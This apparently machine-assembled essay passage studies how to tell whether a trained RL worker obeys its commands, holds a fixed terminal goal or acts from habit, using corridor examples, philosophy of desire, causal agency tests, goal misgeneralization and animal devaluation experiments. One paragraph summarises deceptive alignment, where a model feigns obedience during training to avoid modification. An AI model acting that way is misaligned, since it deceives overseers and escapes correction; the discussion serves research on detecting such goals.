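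The corridor can produce the same habit. Suppose every training episode starts in cell 2 and keeps one command throughout. Once the worker is competent, it enters cell 3 only under "right end" and cell 1 only under "left end". Cell 2 is then the only place where it needs the command to choose correctly. In cell 3, the rule "go right" earns as much pseudo-reward as the rule "go towards the commanded end", so training doesn't favour the second. A table with a separate entry for each command could preserve what the worker learned from early exploration, but a neural network shares its weights between commands, so later training may overwrite that learning.

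The resulting scene-driven worker obeys in cell 2 but always continues right from cell 3. By the same reasoning, it always continues left from cell 1, so it doesn't favour either end. *DeRail* describes a similar unevenness in robots, where a policy chooses nearly the same movement under different instructions in some states but clearly distinct movements in others.

This habit is stored in the weights as a link between a scene and an action, so refreshing the command or wiping the memory does not remove it. Moving the worker back to cell 2 makes it obey again temporarily, but a lasting fix requires training in which the command sometimes changes in cell 3.

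### The weights favour one outcome

A worker might also head for the right end from everywhere, whatever the command. This could happen if the task reward was always at the right end during training and the manager gave only the command "right end". A network that ignored its command would then have earned just as much pseudo-reward as one that used it. When the manager first commands "left end", the network has had no training on that command and may treat it like "right end".

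In a bare corridor, a rule of stepping right in every cell would look the same as a fixed destination, so the example needs a second lane beside the first. The fixed-destination worker also needs a map that shows any obstacles and the ability to plan routes on it. Its weights give cell 4 the highest score under both commands. If a barrier appears between cells 3 and 4 while this worker is in cell 3, the worker moves into the second lane, passes the barrier and enters cell 4 from the side. The scene-driven worker keeps stepping into the barrier, unless the barrier changes the scene enough to break the habit.

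The two workers choose these directions in the original corridor:

| Cell | Scene-driven, "right end" | Scene-driven, "left end" | Fixed-destination, "right end" | Fixed-destination, "left end" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | left | left | right | right |
| 2 | right | left | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | right | right |

The fixed-destination worker stores an outcome and uses it to choose actions, so its destination stays the same if it gets a new command, has an empty memory or starts in a different cell. To change the destination, someone would have to retrain the worker, edit its weights or replace it. Of the four workers, it comes closest to having a terminal goal, though having a destination that commands can't change may not be enough to qualify.

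The missing bias in FuN's worker limits both of these weight-based causes. If the sum changes from 11g to −11g while everything else stays the same, every action's score changes sign, and the most probable action becomes the least probable. The worker therefore can't prefer the same action under exactly opposite goals. However, the manager learns its own space of directions, in which "left end" and "right end" may not be exact opposites.

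### Four identical walks

Suppose all four workers start in cell 2 of the original corridor with the command "right end". Each steps into cell 3, where the manager changes the worker's goal to "left end". Suppose also that the worker with a memory acts on the majority of its last three commands, and that its memory starts with three copies of "right end".

| Worker | Command it reads in cell 3 | Why it steps right | What would turn it round |
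| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cached command | "right end" | The manager has not yet overwritten the cache | Refreshing the cache |
| Slow memory | "left end" | Two of its last three commands were "right end" | Clearing the memory, or one more "left end" |
| Scene-driven | "left end" | It always goes right from cell 3 | Moving it to cell 2, or retraining |
| Fixed-destination | "left end" | It plans a route to cell 4 under every command | Retraining |

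An observer who records only positions sees the sequence 2, 3, 4 from every worker. Recording the manager's decisions as well would reveal an outdated manager, because it would still be choosing "right end". It wouldn't distinguish these four cases, because the manager has chosen "left end" in all of them.

Repeating the same trial doesn't help distinguish the four workers either. Each is certain to step right under these conditions, so by Bayes' rule the step leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the observer initially gives the fixed-destination worker a probability of one in a hundred, that probability is still one in a hundred after a thousand identical walks.

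## What it means for a goal to be terminal for the worker

In the cake example from *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, the shopper fetching cocoa spares the eggs because the cake needs them. The errand also matters only while it helps make the cake. If the oven breaks beyond repair, or a tin of cocoa turns up at the back of the cupboard, the shopper has no reason to go on.

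A reader commenting on the essay described two ways to keep a subgoal from damaging its purpose. An agent can check each action against the purpose before taking it, or it can pursue the subgoal under standing restrictions, such as making only local, reversible changes. Unlike checking, restrictions don't require access to the purpose, so a designer could give a reward-blind worker some of them, for instance by subtracting points for broken eggs. They would affect how the worker fetches the cocoa, but the worker couldn't learn from them that the cake has been cancelled. For that, it would need to know what the cocoa was for, which reward hiding prevents.

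A human helper sent out for cocoa without being told about the cake would also keep walking after the oven broke. But the helper would probably turn back on hearing the news, and a reward-blind worker would not. Suppose every cell of the corridor had a sign showing which end currently holds the task reward. The worker could read the sign, but its pseudo-reward under a given command would not depend on what the sign showed, so it would gain nothing in training by responding.

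The one exception is when the sign and the command always agreed during training, because the worker might then learn to follow the sign and ignore the command. Such a worker would turn round when the task reward moved, but only because it treated the sign as a second command.

### Three properties

Three properties help sort these cases. A policy has command dependence if it changes course when its command changes. It has upstream sensitivity if it stops pursuing the goal when the goal no longer serves its purpose, even though the command stays the same. It has outcome dependence if it changes its actions when they no longer lead to the goal, for example because a barrier has appeared or someone has reversed the controls.

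| | Command dependence | Upstream sensitivity | Outcome dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True instrumental pursuer | Yes, if the new command serves the purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Obedient blind worker | Yes | No | Yes, if it can plan or retrain |
| Worker whose goal has become terminal | No | No | Yes |
| Habit | No, once the scene has triggered it | No | No |

An agent that pursues a goal purely as a means to something else treats a command to pursue it as advice. For example, a shopper who wants cocoa and is told to try another shop will go only if that shop might have cocoa.

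Only the true instrumental pursuer has upstream sensitivity, so a worker that keeps heading for the right end after the task reward has moved isn't one. But hiding the reward from the worker had already ruled that out. An obedient worker, a worker with a terminal goal and a worker acting from habit would all keep going, so the observation can't distinguish between them. The same persistence would be more informative in a person, because people can usually tell when an errand has become pointless.

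A worker with a terminal goal differs from an obedient worker in whether its behavior depends on commands, and from a worker acting out of habit in whether its behavior depends on outcomes. These differences can be matters of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) defines an intrinsic desire as a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. For example, a father may want his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep.

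A worker could have such a mixture. Suppose it can plan, values reaching the commanded end at 1, and also values its first arrival at the right end at b, whatever the command. In cell 3 under "left end", going straight to cell 0 takes three steps and is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Visiting cell 4 first yields b at once and reaches cell 0 on the fifth step, for a total of b + 0.9⁴, or about b + 0.656. So the worker makes the detour only if b is more than about 0.154. The threshold is higher in cells 1 and 2, which are further from the right end. With b = 0.1, the worker obeys from all three cells, even though the right end is partly terminal for it.

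### How means become ends in people

Philosophers and psychologists have long discussed how people come to want a means for its own sake. John Stuart Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* (1863) is money, which has no more appeal of its own than a heap of glittering pebbles. People first want money for what it buys. By association they come to want it for itself, and the desire to own it can keep growing while the desires it used to serve decline. Mill thought people can come to love virtue in the same way. In his terms, money or virtue has then become part of the person's happiness.

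G. E. Moore ridiculed this last step in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are not part of anyone's pleasant feelings. Moore accused Mill of erasing the distinction between means and ends on which Mill's own theory depended. Saying that the right end has become "part of" the worker's reward would be the same mistake. The place and the pseudo-reward are separate things, and the designer could start giving the pseudo-reward for a different place. It is an open question whether the worker would still go to the old one.

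Mill argued that a person who took no pleasure in virtue, and felt no pain at lacking it, would not want it for itself. On his view, even an acquired end still depends on the pleasure it brings. Similarly, if a worker's pursuit of a goal faded once the pseudo-reward stopped, the goal would not be terminal in the sense used here. Mill also recognised that people sometimes keep doing things from habit after they stop desiring them, which is the human counterpart of the last row in the table.

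The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives can become independent of their origins. A man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. His need to earn a living explains how the longing began but no longer sustains it, a link Allport called "historical, not functional".

Most of Allport's evidence concerns upstream sensitivity, because it describes activities that continue after their purpose has gone. Some of it may show only habit. He cites rats that kept to a long, difficult path for a time after learning an easier one, which looks like a lack of outcome dependence. He also cites rats that were still cleaning their ears unusually often a month after an experimenter began applying an irritant, by which time a microscope showed no irritation.

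Allport expected more of a motive, including that it should overcome obstacles. William McDougall objected that if skills could turn into motives, perfected skills such as walking and dressing should have enormous driving force. Allport conceded that a skill usually loses its drive once it becomes automatic, and he restricted his principle to skills that people are still acquiring and to interests, such as science or art, that nobody completes.

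The sailor is a convincing example because his motive changed. When he needed the wages, he would presumably have left a ship that stopped paying him, but now he would sail without pay. A reward-blind worker never had any upstream sensitivity to lose. So even on the first day of training, when it may not be pursuing anything yet, the worker shows Allport's sign that a means has become an end.

Terminalization could still happen in such a worker, but it would have to start from the pseudo-reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's proposal that reward learning creates new intrinsic desires. For example, a baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, its mother's presence regularly precedes both, and the baby comes to want her presence for its own sake. The worker's nearest equivalent to the full stomach is the pseudo-reward. Through a similar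 process, the worker would come to want the places its manager commands most often for their own sake, whether or not they ever led to the task reward.

### Four descriptions of an obedient worker

Suppose a worker goes to whichever end the manager names, so that neither end is terminal for it under every command. It might still be described as valuing each end for its own sake while the command is in force. It could also be described as valuing obedience, with the command only determining what obedience requires at the moment.

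In the second case, the wish to reach the right end would be what philosophers call a realizer desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to be civil and therefore wants not to yell at a drunken reveller outside the window. Keeping quiet is itself a way of being civil, rather than a means to it. Similarly, arriving at cell 4 under the command "right end" is itself obedience.

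The entry notes that people find it hard to tell intrinsic and realizer desires apart by introspection. Giving a worker a way to change its command would help to tell them apart. Suppose cell 3 contains a switch that swaps the two commands, and pulling it takes one step. The worker is in cell 3 and its command is "left end". Walking to cell 0 is worth 0.81. Pulling the switch and then stepping into cell 4 is worth 0.9, because it earns the pseudo-reward on the second step. A worker that values obeying whatever command is in force therefore pulls the switch. A worker that currently values the left end leaves the switch alone, because pulling it would lead to cell 4 instead.

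A small detail of training can determine which of these workers emerges. The corridor's learning rule scores the next cell under the old command, so pulling the switch counts as a wasted step, worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. If the rule instead used the command in force after the step, pulling the switch would be worth 0.9 and the worker would learn to do it. Most workers have no such switch, so both descriptions predict the same steps for them.

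A third description is that the worker values nothing and only maps inputs to actions. Aristotle's account of artefacts offers some support for this. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that the ends of an AI system are external to it, like those of a bed. A bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it that way, whereas wood burns because of what wood is. By this reasoning, the goal belongs to the manager or the designer, and the worker has no goal of its own.

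That may be correct about where the goal comes from, but a worker with a fixed destination also got its goal from training, and it behaves very differently from an obedient one. Fourie also points out that people can impose different ends at different levels of a complex artefact, and that these can conflict. An outdated command creates such a conflict between the worker's function and the whole agent's.

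Calling a worker a "mere mapping" is more useful if it means that the worker's choices don't depend on their outcomes. Suppose someone reverses the controls, so that the action "right" moves the worker left. A worker that follows a frozen table of Q-values and starts in cell 2 with the goal "right end" chooses "right", moves to cell 1 and then cell 0, and keeps pushing against the wall. A worker that could plan, and whose map included the reversal, would choose "left" and reach cell 4. Both workers are mappings in the mathematical sense, but only the planner's choice depends on where its actions lead.

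Philosophers who define desire in terms of action make a similar distinction. On the simplest such theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this theory, a person who stutters would desire to stutter. A common refinement requires that the agent be disposed to take whatever actions it believes will bring the thing about. The planner comes close to meeting this condition, but the frozen table does not. Other theories require pleasure or a sense that the desired thing is good, and nothing suggests that either worker has these.

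The fourth description is that the worker has whatever goals best predict its behaviour. Philosophers called interpretationists take roughly this view of human desires. Some computer scientists have proposed a formal version, in which a system is an agent if citing an objective makes the description of its behaviour shorter. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to the formal version. A very simple system may have so few possible behaviours that no objective can shorten the description. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it might count a rock as an agent because the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

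Both objections apply to the corridor. A fixed policy there consists of only eight left-or-right choices, four for each command, so "it goes to the commanded end" is barely shorter than a list of them. If the observer has seen only the command "right end", then "it wants the right end" and "it wants to obey" predict its behavior equally well. The observer therefore can't use the fourth description to choose between the others until someone varies the commands, the controls and the switch.

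### A goal in the weights or a pointer to one

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) discusses trained networks that search for actions which score well on some objective. It describes two ways such a network can acquire information about the objective that training rewards. Training can build the rewarded objective into the network's own objective, which the paper calls internalization. Alternatively, the network can learn about the rewarded objective through its inputs, as it learns any other fact about the world, and its own objective may then come to "point to" that information.

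The obedient worker resembles the network with a pointer. Its weights contain something like the rule "go to the place the command names". A worker that heads for the right end under every command has instead internalised the place itself. The comparison is loose because the paper's pointer leads to the objective that training rewards, whereas the worker's leads to one of many places. Still, it explains how an obedient worker's goals can change while its rule stays the same.

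*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* also gives reasons why training might favour one arrangement over the other. A pointer can make the network simpler, because the network doesn't have to store what it can read from its surroundings. An internalised objective saves the time needed to look things up. In a feudal agent, this suggests that a worker whose manager uses many commands should end up with pointers, since storing every place would be cumbersome. If the manager only ever commands "right end", the worker can easily store that place and gains nothing from reading the command. The paper describes its analysis as speculative, and this extension to feudal agents is speculative too.

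*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* notes that the information training puts in a network's weights can include expectations about which tasks it is likely to receive, as well as goals. Suppose 99% of a worker's training commands were "right end", and it now reads "left end" through a noisy channel that is right nine times in ten. The prior odds that the real command is "right end" are 99 to 1, and the reading divides them by nine, leaving 11 to 1. A perfectly obedient worker would therefore go right. If it read the channel three times independently and got "left end" each time, the odds would fall to about 1 to 7 and it would go left. A worker with a terminal goal of reaching the right end would still go right, however many times it read "left end".

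A worker can also obey as a means to something else. In what the paper calls deceptive alignment, a network pursues the rewarded objective because it would otherwise be modified, and stops once that threat has passed. This requires an objective that extends beyond the network's next weight update, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat will end. The corridor worker's sixteen-number table meets none of these conditions. A much more capable worker might meet them all, and its command dependence during training would then be little evidence of what it valued.

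The paper gives an example of how rewarded behaviour can fail to determine the objective. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A network whose goal is button presses and one whose goal is light behave identically. The environment contains a clue, because the reward comes with the light and not with the press. A reward-blind worker doesn't get even this clue about its purpose, because its pseudo-reward comes when it reaches its goal.

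### A causal test

Kenton and colleagues propose a formal test for whether a system cares about something for its own sake. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their method represents a situation as a diagram of causes and effects, where each variable has a mechanism that determines how it depends on its causes. Experimenters change one mechanism at a time, in a way the system can detect, and see whether the system's policy changes.

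In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters make the left square the likely place for the cheese, an informed mouse goes left. It also goes left if they instead make the floor so slippery that it slips three quarters of the time.

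The mouse's policy thus responds to both the cheese and the ice. Suppose the experimenters make the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse no longer has any reason to adjust to the ice, so the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

The general definition concerns two variables, W and V. A causal arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is a terminal mechanism edge if it meets two conditions:

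1. V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's mechanism after the experimenters have removed W's effects on the variables it directly influences.
2. V's mechanism stops responding once they have removed V's own effects on the variables it directly influences.

The first condition separates ends from means. The second ensures that V changes because of its consequences. For the mouse, V is the choice of direction and W is the reward of getting the cheese.

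The same test works on a simplified corridor, where the worker chooses once between the two ends. The command and the place reached together determine the pseudo-reward, and the place also determines the task reward. After every change, the experimenters retrain the worker until its policy settles.

| What the experimenters change | Does the policy change? | Does it still change after they remove the variable's downstream effects? | Result |
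| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the manager picks commands | No | – | No edge |
| Which action leads to which place | Yes | No | The place is instrumental |
| Which place earns the pseudo-reward | Yes | Yes, as it has no downstream effects | The pseudo-reward is terminal |
| Which place earns the task reward | No | – | No edge |

If both actions lead to the same place, changes to the pseudo-reward no longer affect the policy either, provided the worker breaks ties consistently. The edge from the pseudo-reward to the action therefore also meets the second condition, so the pseudo-reward counts as terminal and each commanded place as instrumental to it.

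Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor follows the critic's estimates, so it responds to changes in how actions affect the world only when those estimates change. The test finds that the actor and critic are two agents with different goals. In a feudal pair, it would presumably also find two agents, a worker that pursues the pseudo-reward and a manager that pursues the task reward.

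These results depend on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a diagram leaves out an agent's real goal but includes that goal's direct causes, the method labels those causes as goals. An analyst who omitted the pseudo-reward would find that the worker responds to how actions lead to places even when the commanded place no longer affects the task reward, and would therefore classify that place as terminal.

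The test also depends on retraining. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a thermostat isn't an agent because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. For the same reason, they treat a reinforcement learning process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Schroeder's theory of desire has a similar consequence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, so a policy that has stopped learning would have no desires.

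The frozen table of Q-values fits this judgement well, but a planner is a harder case. Suppose a worker's weights are frozen and it plans routes on a map that shows any changes to the corridor. If the analyst treats the map as the worker's way of learning about changes, the worker's policy adapts without retraining, even if the pseudo-reward no longer depends on the place, because the pseudo-reward doesn't affect frozen weights. The place itself then counts as terminal. This is true of both an obedient planner, whose place changes with the command, and one that heads to the right end under every command.

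The competing descriptions of the worker may therefore be correct about different systems. The training process optimizes the pseudo-reward, which is close to valuing obedience. Once training stops, a frozen lookup table doesn't value anything, but a frozen planner can value each place while it is commanded to go there.

Retraining can also hide the goal an investigator is looking for. Suppose a worker trained only on the command "right end" now goes right under every command. Experimenters then retrain it with pseudo-reward for reaching the left end, and it learns to go left. They can correctly conclude that the training process favored the right end only as a means to pseudo-reward, but not that the same was true of the network, which before the retraining would have gone right whatever the manager commanded. The guarantee that Kenton and colleagues prove for their method doesn't cover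 this worker, because it assumes that an agent chooses optimally in every situation, and this worker makes the wrong choice under "left end". To detect a goal fixed in the weights, experimenters have to change the command without retraining the worker.

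## Behavioural tests and what each can show

Experimenters can change the worker's command, its memory or the corridor without retraining the worker, then watch where it goes. A worker can fail any of these tests for reasons unrelated to what it values, so each test needs a control or a companion test.

### Changing the command

The most direct test is to swap the command. Giving "left end" at the start of an episode, while the worker is in cell 2, shows whether the command selects the task. Giving it later, when the worker is in cell 3, shows whether a new command can stop a task in progress. The scene-driven worker passes the early swap and fails the late one, while the fixed-destination worker fails both. Experimenters who change commands only between episodes will therefore mistake the scene-driven worker for an obedient one.

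A late swap has two main confounds. The new command may not have reached the worker, or the worker may still be acting on its memory of the old one. Continuing to watch the worker often helps, because arriving in cell 4 doesn't end the episode under "left end". The cached-command worker turns round once the manager overwrites the cache. The slow-memory worker turns round in cell 4, because two of its last three commands are now "left end". The fixed-destination worker stays in cell 4. The scene-driven worker may step back into cell 3, but from there it goes right again.

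The experimenters can also clear the worker's memory and leave the new command in place. If the worker then turns round, the old goal was probably in its memory. But clearing the memory may also erase useful information, such as where the worker has already been, and without that information it might turn round by accident. As a control, the experimenters can clear the memory without changing the command. An obedient worker should then carry on as before.

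Another test is to blank the command or replace it with nonsense. A worker that still heads for the right end doesn't need the command to get there. However, a network that has never received a blank command may respond to it arbitrarily, for example by treating a row of zeros like "right end". Trying several nonsense commands reduces this risk.

The worker in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* acts at random whenever its goals sum to zero, so blanking them reveals nothing about it. Bringing the sum to zero would also take eleven blank goals in a row. The manager occasionally issued a random goal during training to encourage exploration, so random goals aren't nonsense to this worker.

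### Holding the command fixed

A test with one fixed command can't distinguish an obedient worker from one with a terminal goal, so comparing several fixed commands is more useful. A worker that ignored its command would behave the same way under all of them.

Vezhnevets and colleagues made this comparison in two games. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, they recorded the goals that the manager issued during play, gave the worker one of these goals as a constant input for a whole episode, and mapped where the submarine spent its time. Different goals sent it to different areas or produced different manoeuvres, and under one goal it went up for air. In the other game, a water maze consisting of a circular pool with a hidden platform, they drew goals at random and held each for 200 steps. Different goals produced different paths from the same starting point.

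These experiments are good evidence of command dependence. They also largely rule out memory of earlier goals as an explanation, because after eleven steps the worker's sum contains only the held goal. But nobody changed the goal during a run, so the experiments don't show whether the worker would have dropped it in response to a new command. A submarine that keeps surfacing under a constant "surface" command is only following that command. FuN's goals are also directions with no endpoint, so the experiments couldn't show whether the worker would stop after reaching a goal.

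Surfacing for air is useful in Seaquest, and this worker also learned from the task reward, so it may have learned to surface partly because of that reward. The published evidence is a small set of maps and paths, with no count of how often the worker followed its goal.

### Changing the corridor

Experimenters can make the goal useless by moving the task reward to the left end while the command stays at "right end". This test is uninformative for a reward-blind worker, but more useful for an agent that can see what its subgoal is for. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model moved through a grid in which a key opened a door on the way to the goal. After the experimenters removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. This may not mean that it valued keys. Arghal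 and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Experimenters block the usual route with a barrier between cells 3 and 4, leave the second lane open, and see whether the worker goes round. Failing to go round is weak evidence of habit, because the worker may be unable to detect the barrier or plan a detour. A worker might also change course only because the scene looks different. Putting the barrier in the unused lane instead would show whether its appearance alone makes the worker change course.

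Moving the goal object helps to show what an agent is heading for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. This showed that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin wherever it was, but it might have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right. So they made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". One confound is that an agent may fail to recognise a familiar object in an unfamiliar place.

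The last test offers the worker a costly way to keep pursuing a goal that the manager has revoked. Suppose the command is now "left end", the worker is in cell 3, and a gate blocks cell 4. The gate opens if the worker holds a lever for k steps. As in the earlier example of mixed motives, the worker values reaching the commanded end at 1 and its first arrival at the right end at b. Going straight to cell 0 is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Opening the gate, visiting cell 4 and then walking to cell 0 is worth 0.9ᵏ(b + 0.9⁴). The worker therefore opens the gate only if

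b > 0.81/0.9ᵏ − 0.656

With no waiting, the threshold is about 0.154, as before. It rises to 0.244 for one step of waiting, 0.344 for two and 0.455 for three. If the worker will hold the lever for two steps but not three, b is between 0.344 and 0.455.

This calculation assumes that the worker plans well, knows what the lever does and discounts at 0.9. A worker that discounts more steeply will give up less for the same b. A worker that has often used the lever may pull it from habit, and one that hasn't received the new command will pull it to obey the old one.

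### The four workers compared

The table shows each worker's next move. The cache and the memory start each new episode holding its opening command. For the moved-object test, a flag stood at the right end throughout training, and the commands name places, not the flag.

| What the experimenters do | Cached command | Slow memory | Scene-driven | Fixed-destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
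| Start in cell 2 with "left end" | Left | Left | Left | Right |
| Start with "right end" and have the manager switch to "left end" in cell 3 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Make the same switch and write "left end" into the cache | Left | Right | Right | Right |
| Make the same switch and clear the memory | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| Blank the worker's input in cell 3, after "right end" | Unpredictable | Right | Right | Right |
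| Hold "right end" and start in cell 1 | Right | Right | Left | Right |
| Start in cell 2 with "right end", after moving the task reward to the left end | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Start in cell 2 with "right end", after moving the flag to the left end | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Start in cell 3 with "left end" and a barrier before cell 4 | Left | Left | Pushes into the barrier | Takes the second lane |
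| Start in cell 3 with "left end" and a gate before cell 4 | Left | Left | Pushes into the gate | Opens the gate |

Writing to the cache, clearing the memory and adding the barrier are together enough to tell these workers apart.

### Measuring command dependence

Conditional mutual information gives command dependence a number. It measures how much the command reveals about the action when the state is already known:

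I(A; G | S) = Σ p(s) p(g | s) π(a | s, g) log₂[π(a | s, g) / p(a | s)]

The sum is over all states s, commands g and actions a. The term p(a | s) is the probability of the action averaged over the commands, and the result is in bits.

In cell 2, with the two commands equally likely, an obedient worker steps right with probability 1 under "right end" and 0 under "left end", which averages to 1/2. Every term with nonzero probability contains log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1, so the worker scores 1 bit. The fixed-destination worker steps right under both commands, so each such term contains log₂(1 ÷ 1) = 0 and the worker scores 0 bits. A worker that obeys nine times in ten scores about 0.53 bits.

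A worker that always goes to the opposite end also scores 1 bit, because the formula measures how much the command influences the worker, not whether the worker obeys it. Averaging over cells can also mislead, because it hides differences between them. The scene-driven worker scores 1 bit in cell 2 and 0 in cells 1 and 3, for an average of a third of a bit.

To measure command dependence in cell 3, the experimenters also have to put the worker there and choose its command at random. In ordinary episodes, a competent obedient worker enters cell 3 only under "right end", so the formula gives 0 there even if the worker would have turned round at once under the other command.

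A blind reflex that chooses the action "right" on every step also scores 0, like the fixed-destination worker. Telling them apart requires a test of outcome dependence, such as reversing the controls. The same formula works if the wiring of the controls, normal or reversed with equal probability, takes the place of the command. The command is held fixed, and the planners' maps show the current wiring. In cell 2 the scores are:

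| Worker | Bits from the command | Bits from the wiring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obedient planner | 1 | 1 |
| Obedient worker with a frozen table of Q-values | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed-destination planner | 0 | 1 |
| Blind reflex | 0 | 0 |

The test has to keep the wiring fixed while varying the command. If both vary at random and the analyst ignores the wiring, the obedient planner chooses "right" half the time under either command, so its score for command dependence falls to 0.

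### Outcome devaluation in animals

Psychologists face a similar problem with animals, and one of their main tools is outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They then paired food with illness to give some rats an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In the final test, the rats had the lever but received no food. Those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

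With the food withheld, the rats couldn't learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they already knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. The control group showed that illness hadn't simply made the rats less active, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Extended training can remove this sensitivity. In *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, Dezfouli and Balleine report an experiment in which some rats earned 120 deliveries of sugar solution and others 360. The experimenters then let each rat fill up on either sugar or ordinary chow. Moderately trained rats pressed less if they were full of sugar, while heavily trained rats pressed about as much either way. In another test, sugar arrived regularly without any pressing, and each press delayed it by ten seconds. Only the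 moderately trained rats cut back on pressing.

The heavily trained rats' behaviour may be explained without supposing that they valued pressing for its own sake. A common explanation is that they followed stored action values, much as the corridor worker follows its frozen table. Dezfouli and Balleine argue that stored values explain the first result but not the second, because the rats were still receiving sugar and could have learned that pressing delayed it. They propose that practice joins the press to neighbouring actions, such as approaching the food tray, into a single sequence. On their account, the rat chooses the sequence for what it leads to overall, then runs through it without evaluating each step.

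Running through a sequence this way produces recognisable errors. *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) describes a monkey that had learned to press several buttons for a reward and finished the sequence even when the reward came partway through. People make similar slips, such as taking off their socks when they meant to take off only their shoes.

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, looked for such sequences in 15 people. On each trial, participants pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines, then pressed a key to play it. Each first key brought up its usual machine 70% of the time and the other machine 30% of the time. After a win, participants who repeated their first key press also tended to repeat the second, even if a different machine had appeared. They showed no such tendency when they had changed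 their first key press, so the repetition wasn't just a general preference for the winning second key.

A corridor worker could acquire a sequence too. Suppose practice has joined two rightward steps into one unit, which the worker starts in cell 2. It will then enter cell 4 regardless of the command it receives in cell 3, even if it chose the unit only to obey "right end". Starting it in cell 3 under "left end" would distinguish it from the scene-driven worker. The worker with the learned sequence would go left, because no sequence is under way, while the scene-driven worker would go right.

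Persistence is therefore poor evidence of valuing if it lasts only until a familiar sequence ends. It is stronger evidence if the worker continues past that point and finds a new route when the familiar one is blocked. The amount of persistence can also mislead. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* used computational modelling to argue that habitual sequences strengthen through repetition alone, with no contribution from reward. A worker might thus be hardest to divert from the goal it has practised most, whether or not it values that goal.

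Later animal experiments give another reason for caution. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to their food pressed a lever as much as other rats while no food came, but pressed less once the lever delivered food again. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, report that heavily trained actions generally adjust quickly under these conditions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rats valued pressing for itself. The test doesn't transfer easily to a frozen worker, which can't learn from a bad outcome.

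A negative result may also mean that the devaluation was too weak. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which cues associated with a reward prompt actions that earn it. Partial devaluation, such as feeding participants until they were full, left this effect intact, while strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted it.

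### Limits on inferring goals from behaviour

An animal may fail a devaluation test because it is confused or has forgotten something, as Balleine and Dezfouli point out. Weak capability can look like a missing goal in networks too. Arghal and colleagues instructed a language model to reach the goal on grids of different sizes. It made the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids, but only 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. The larger grids were harder, so the lower score does not show that the model was less committed to the goal.

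Even a capable agent's behaviour usually fits many reward functions. Some differ only in scale, and no experiment can separate them, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Others would produce different behaviour in untried situations, so a new test can help tell them apart, as the permeable wall did in CoinRun. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and the experimenters can design its surroundings. They doubt that agents built on language models meet these conditions.

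Langosco and colleagues use a statistical comparison, based on work by Laurent Orseau and others, to ask whether a system is pursuing any goal at all. They call a goal-directed policy an agent and any other policy a device. For an observed path τ, they calculate

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The left-hand sum is over possible reward functions R, and the right-hand sum is over possible devices d. In each, η is the prior probability, assigned before seeing the path. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agent / (p_agent + p_device).

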